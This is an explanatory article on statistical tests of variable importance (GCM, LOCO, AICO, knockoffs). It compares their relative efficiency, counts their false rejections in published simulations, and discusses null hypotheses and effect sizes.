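The generalised covariance measure (GCM) multiplies two sets of residuals, while LOCO compares the errors of two models. Zheng and Raskutti (2025) compare the two methods in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*. For each statistic, they divide the standard deviation by the mean when the variable matters, and square the result. The relative efficiency of the GCM is LOCO's value divided by the GCM's. If it is 3, LOCO needs three times as many observations as the GCM for its mean to be the same number of standard errors from zero.

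In a linear model the calculation is short. Let X̃ be the part of X_j that the other variables do not predict, with variance s², and let σ² be the noise variance. With perfect regressions, one observation contributes

GCM: β X̃² + X̃ ε

LOCO: β² X̃² + 2β X̃ ε

Dividing the LOCO term by β gives β X̃² + 2 X̃ ε, which is the GCM term with the noise doubled. Rescaling changes the mean and the standard deviation equally, so only the doubled noise matters. For normal variables the relative efficiency is

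(2β²s² + 4σ²) / (2β²s² + σ²)

It is always between 1 and 4, whatever the correlation between the variables. For Y = X1 + ε, with a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X2, it is 3.2.

This understates the advantage of the GCM because it assumes that LOCO's normal approximation holds, and the approximation fails under the null hypothesis. In the earlier weak-variable example, Y = 0.1 X1 + X2 + ε, 80% power in a one-sided test requires about 800 observations for the GCM, about 2,500 for LOCO with its ordinary standard error, and 500,000 for the valid version of LOCO on separate data.

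For an additive model, the effect of X_j can be any curve. Let f̃ be the part of that effect that the other variables do not predict. LOCO responds to the size of f̃, but the GCM responds only to its covariance with X̃. When the noise is much larger than the effect, the formulas of Zheng and Raskutti reduce to

relative efficiency ≈ 4 × Corr(X̃, f̃)²

so the GCM needs fewer observations if the correlation is above ½ in absolute value. These are the values for a standard normal X_j that is independent of the other variables:

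| Effect of X_j | Correlation with X_j | Relative efficiency of the GCM |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 4 |
| sin(x) | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| x³ | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| sin(2x) | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| x² | 0 | 0 |

They also study single-index models, in which the expected outcome is a curve applied to one weighted sum of the variables, as in logistic regression. If the curve always rises or always falls, the GCM is at least almost as efficient as LOCO. The proof replaces the curve with its tangent and requires the weighted sum, as predicted from the other variables, to stay above a positive bound. If the variables are normal with mean zero and the sum has no constant term, at least half of the observations violate this requirement, so the theorem does not cover the sigmoid model that they simulate.

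The simulations used boosted trees on 1,000 observations of 20 variables, eight of which mattered. In the linear design, all the tests did about equally well. In the additive design, the GCM found more of the relevant variables than LOCO but missed those with quadratic or cosine effects. With interactions, every method missed most of the relevant variables. In another design, X2 was a proxy for X1, with a correlation of up to 0.9. The GCM found X1 at every correlation, while LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries. The reported accuracy, false discovery rate and average p-values do not show whether either test kept its 5% level.

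The GCM and LOCO were also used to select variables for predicting the prices of 1,863 Airbnb listings in Quebec City. With boosted trees, the mean squared error was 0.251 for the GCM's variables and 0.296 for LOCO's. The GCM tended to keep more variables, so its lower error is evidence of power but little evidence about false rejections. The GCM is slower because it trains two models for every variable, while LOCO trains one per variable plus the full model.

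Masking a variable with its mean, as AICO does, avoids retraining. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the masking estimate has at least as large a variance as LOCO's, but their own criterion compares the variance with the mean. In the linear example with correlation 0.9, the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is 6 for masking and 23 for LOCO. Masking would therefore need about a quarter as many observations as LOCO, because X2 cannot compensate for X1 unless the model is retrained. This calculation assumes that the true regression function is known. With a trained model, masking tests a different null hypothesis.

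### Counting false rejections

In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn compare their test with five other methods. The outcome depended on 12 of 19 variables through linear terms, curves and products. In each of ten runs, they trained a network on a million observations and tested it on 500,000. Every method found all 12 variables in every run, except that knockoffs generated by a neural network missed three of them in one or two runs. With samples this large, the experiment can show little about which methods have more power.

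The seven irrelevant variables are more informative, with 70 chances of a false rejection over ten runs. A valid test should reject about 3.5 times at the 5% level and 0.7 times at the 1% level. The table gives the counts, including those from a second set of simulations with a binary outcome.

| Method | Numeric outcome, 5% | Numeric outcome, 1% | Binary outcome, 5% | Binary outcome, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
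| AICO | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LOCO | 2 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Holdout randomisation test | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Conditional permutation test | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Knockoffs from a neural network | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Knockoffs from a normal model | 21 | 21 | 11 | 11 |

According to the paper, LOCO and both resampling tests produce more false discoveries than AICO for the numeric outcome. At the 5% level, this is a fair criticism of the conditional permutation test, but LOCO's 2 false discoveries and the holdout test's 4 are about what a valid test should produce.

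The binary outcome is stranger, because LOCO rejected 33 times at both the 1% and 5% levels. A test with the right null distribution rejects about five times as often at 5% as at 1%. The equal counts mean that no p-value fell between 1% and 5%, which suggests that LOCO was detecting real differences. This version of LOCO compares two trained networks, and with 500,000 test observations, a slight difference in how well they trained is enough for a rejection. If each network is equally likely to have trained better, LOCO will reject about half the time, which is close to the observed 33 of 70. AICO's four rejections at the 1% level may similarly come from a network that relied slightly on an irrelevant variable.

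The knockoff rows are not comparable with the others because knockoffs control the false discovery rate. At a 5% target, the filter needs at least 20 selections, but this design has only 19 variables, so the runs must have used a looser rule.

None of the seven irrelevant variables was correlated with a relevant one, so the comparison omits the hardest case, which X2 represents in the running example. The paper varies the size of the test set for AICO. With 1,000 test observations, AICO still detected all 12 variables in every run for the numeric outcome. For the binary outcome, it never detected the variable that acts through exp(x), and it detected the one that acts through sin(x) in three of ten runs. AICO also ran more than a thousand times faster than LOCO, which had to train 19 more networks.

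*Semi-knockoffs* uses much smaller samples, with 300 observations of 50 variables, and runs 50 repetitions. Again, the inventors of a method are testing it. In one design the outcome was linear in a quarter of the variables, and neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.6. LOCO on separate data rejected true null hypotheses too often, although it had kept its error rate at the intended level with 500 observations in the simulations of Chen, Jia and colleagues. The tests that widen the standard error made few discoveries. The holdout randomisation test had clearly less power than the methods that train on all the data. Setting data aside lowered the R² of the boosted trees from 0.91 to 0.89 and left fewer observations for the test.

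In another design, Y was one variable X_l plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and a neighbouring variable was a noisy copy of X_l with a correlation of about 0.9. The distilled conditional randomisation test had low power. According to the paper, the test first regresses Y on the other variables, and this removes most of the signal because the copy can stand in for X_l. The Semi-knockoffs test had the highest power when it used five shuffles per observation instead of one.

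That explanation seems incomplete. The outcome is linear, and the classical t-test's statistic would be centred near 13, so the test would detect X_l almost every time. Enough signal to detect X_l therefore remains after the regression, and the distilled test probably failed because of how the researchers fitted it. The design also shows how much power flexible tests can lose when a linear model is adequate.

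### Right under one null and wrong under another

Raskutti and colleagues simulated data from ten mechanisms to show how the choice of null hypothesis affects comparisons of importance methods. Each mechanism had 18 variables, six with a deliberate structure, and 50, 500 or 5,000 observations. They scored each method by the share of its total importance that went to null variables. They then changed which variables counted as null without changing the importance scores.

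In the running example, X2 receives a third of the Shapley shares of accuracy. That attribution is wrong if the null hypothesis is conditional independence, but not if it is marginal independence.

Several methods looked wrong in the simulations for this reason alone:

| Mechanism | Method | Variables that receive importance | A mistake under | Correct under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant variables with correlated stand-ins | Correlation with Y | The stand-ins | Conditional, risk and functional nulls | Marginal null |
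| Causal chains with every link measured | SAGE | The earlier links | Conditional, risk and functional nulls | Marginal and causal nulls |
| Near-copies that both appear in the formula | Integrated gradients, permutation importance | The copies | Conditional and risk nulls | Marginal and functional nulls |
| Y depends on x², and a noisy copy of x² is also a variable | Lasso | The noisy copy | Conditional and functional nulls | Marginal null, and risk null for linear models |

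The entry for near-copies is an approximation, because conditional independence is strictly false for a noisy copy.

Differences in power are clearest where all the null hypotheses agree. In three of the mechanisms (linear effects, quadratic effects and products of pairs), all six structured variables matter under every definition. The GCM gave almost no importance to the quadratic variables. Correlation and the lasso missed both the quadratic variables and the products. MinShap gave the products exactly zero importance, as it does for the exclusive-or pair. LOCO can in principle detect products, but the boosted trees did not learn them well enough from 500 observations.

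Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods test the same null hypothesis. The AICO comparison does not meet this condition, because AICO tests a median effect in one trained model, LOCO compares two trained models, and the other four methods test conditional independence.

In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Yasenov and Adams-Cohen pair each definition of importance with an estimator that targets it, such as LOCO for what a variable adds to all the others. They then vary the prediction model, using two tabular foundation models, three versions of boosted trees and a penalised linear regression. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a new data set as context and do not adjust their weights to it. The 48 scenarios combine 200 or 1,000 observations, 10 or 50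 variables, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four shapes of the regression function.

The foundation models generally did as well as boosted trees or better. When the outcome depended only on products of variables, the typical scaled error of the LOCO estimates was about 0.03 for the foundation models and 0.04 to 0.06 for boosted trees. One of the exceptions was the setting with products, 1,000 observations, 50 variables and a correlation of 0.9, where boosted trees picked out the variables that add information better than either foundation model.

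The study reports no p-values. It gives each method the true number of relevant variables and checks whether the top-ranked ones are right, so it cannot estimate a false rejection rate. Its prediction errors are still relevant to power, because prediction error acts as extra noise in tests that use residuals. With products, the avoidable prediction error was 22% and 27% of the variance of Y for the foundation models and 40% to 55% for boosted trees. Noise accounted for another 20%. If the formula for a linear effect from the previous section is a rough guide, a residual-based test would need about 1.3 to 1.8 times as many observations with boosted trees as with a foundation model.

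### Significance and size

With enough data, a test will reject the null hypothesis even when the effect is too small to matter. Take Y = 0.01 X1 + X2 + ε, with independent standard normal variables and a million observations. The t statistic of X1 is centred at 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Yet leaving out X1 raises the mean squared error by only 0.0001, compared with a noise variance of 1. A 95% interval for this increase would run from about 0.00006 to 0.00014, showing that X1 hardly matters.

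An interval is just as useful when the test does not reject. With 100 observations, a true coefficient of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9 with another variable, a typical p-value is 0.38 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.65. The data are compatible with no effect and with an effect three times the true size, so dropping the variable as useless would be a mistake.

The most powerful tests do not always give a useful estimate of effect size. The GCM estimates an average covariance, which can be zero for a variable that matters and is in units of X_j times units of Y. An analyst can report a p-value from the GCM or the projected covariance measure alongside a LOCO interval. The ordinary LOCO interval is unreliable when the variable's importance is close to zero, and the analyst then needs one of the wider versions.

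AICO uses the same binomial distribution for its test and for a confidence interval for the median effect. With 500,000 effects, the number that fall below the true median has a standard deviation of about 354. When the effects are sorted, the ones about 911 places below and above the middle are the endpoints of a 99% interval. In the simulation with a numeric outcome, the interval for a binary variable with a coefficient of 5 ran from 24.95 to 25.04.

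In the simulation with a binary outcome, the variable that acts through exp(x) had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ but a median effect of only about 10⁻¹⁷, with an interval whose upper end was 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The effect was statistically significant but had no practical size, at least for the median observation. Even the largest median effect of any variable was only 4 × 10⁻⁷, although the outcome depended strongly on that variable. The network's predicted probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1 for most observations, so masking any variable barely changed the loss on them. Masking could greatly reduce accuracy on the few observations near the boundary between the two classes without moving the median, so an interval for the mean effect would also be worth reporting.
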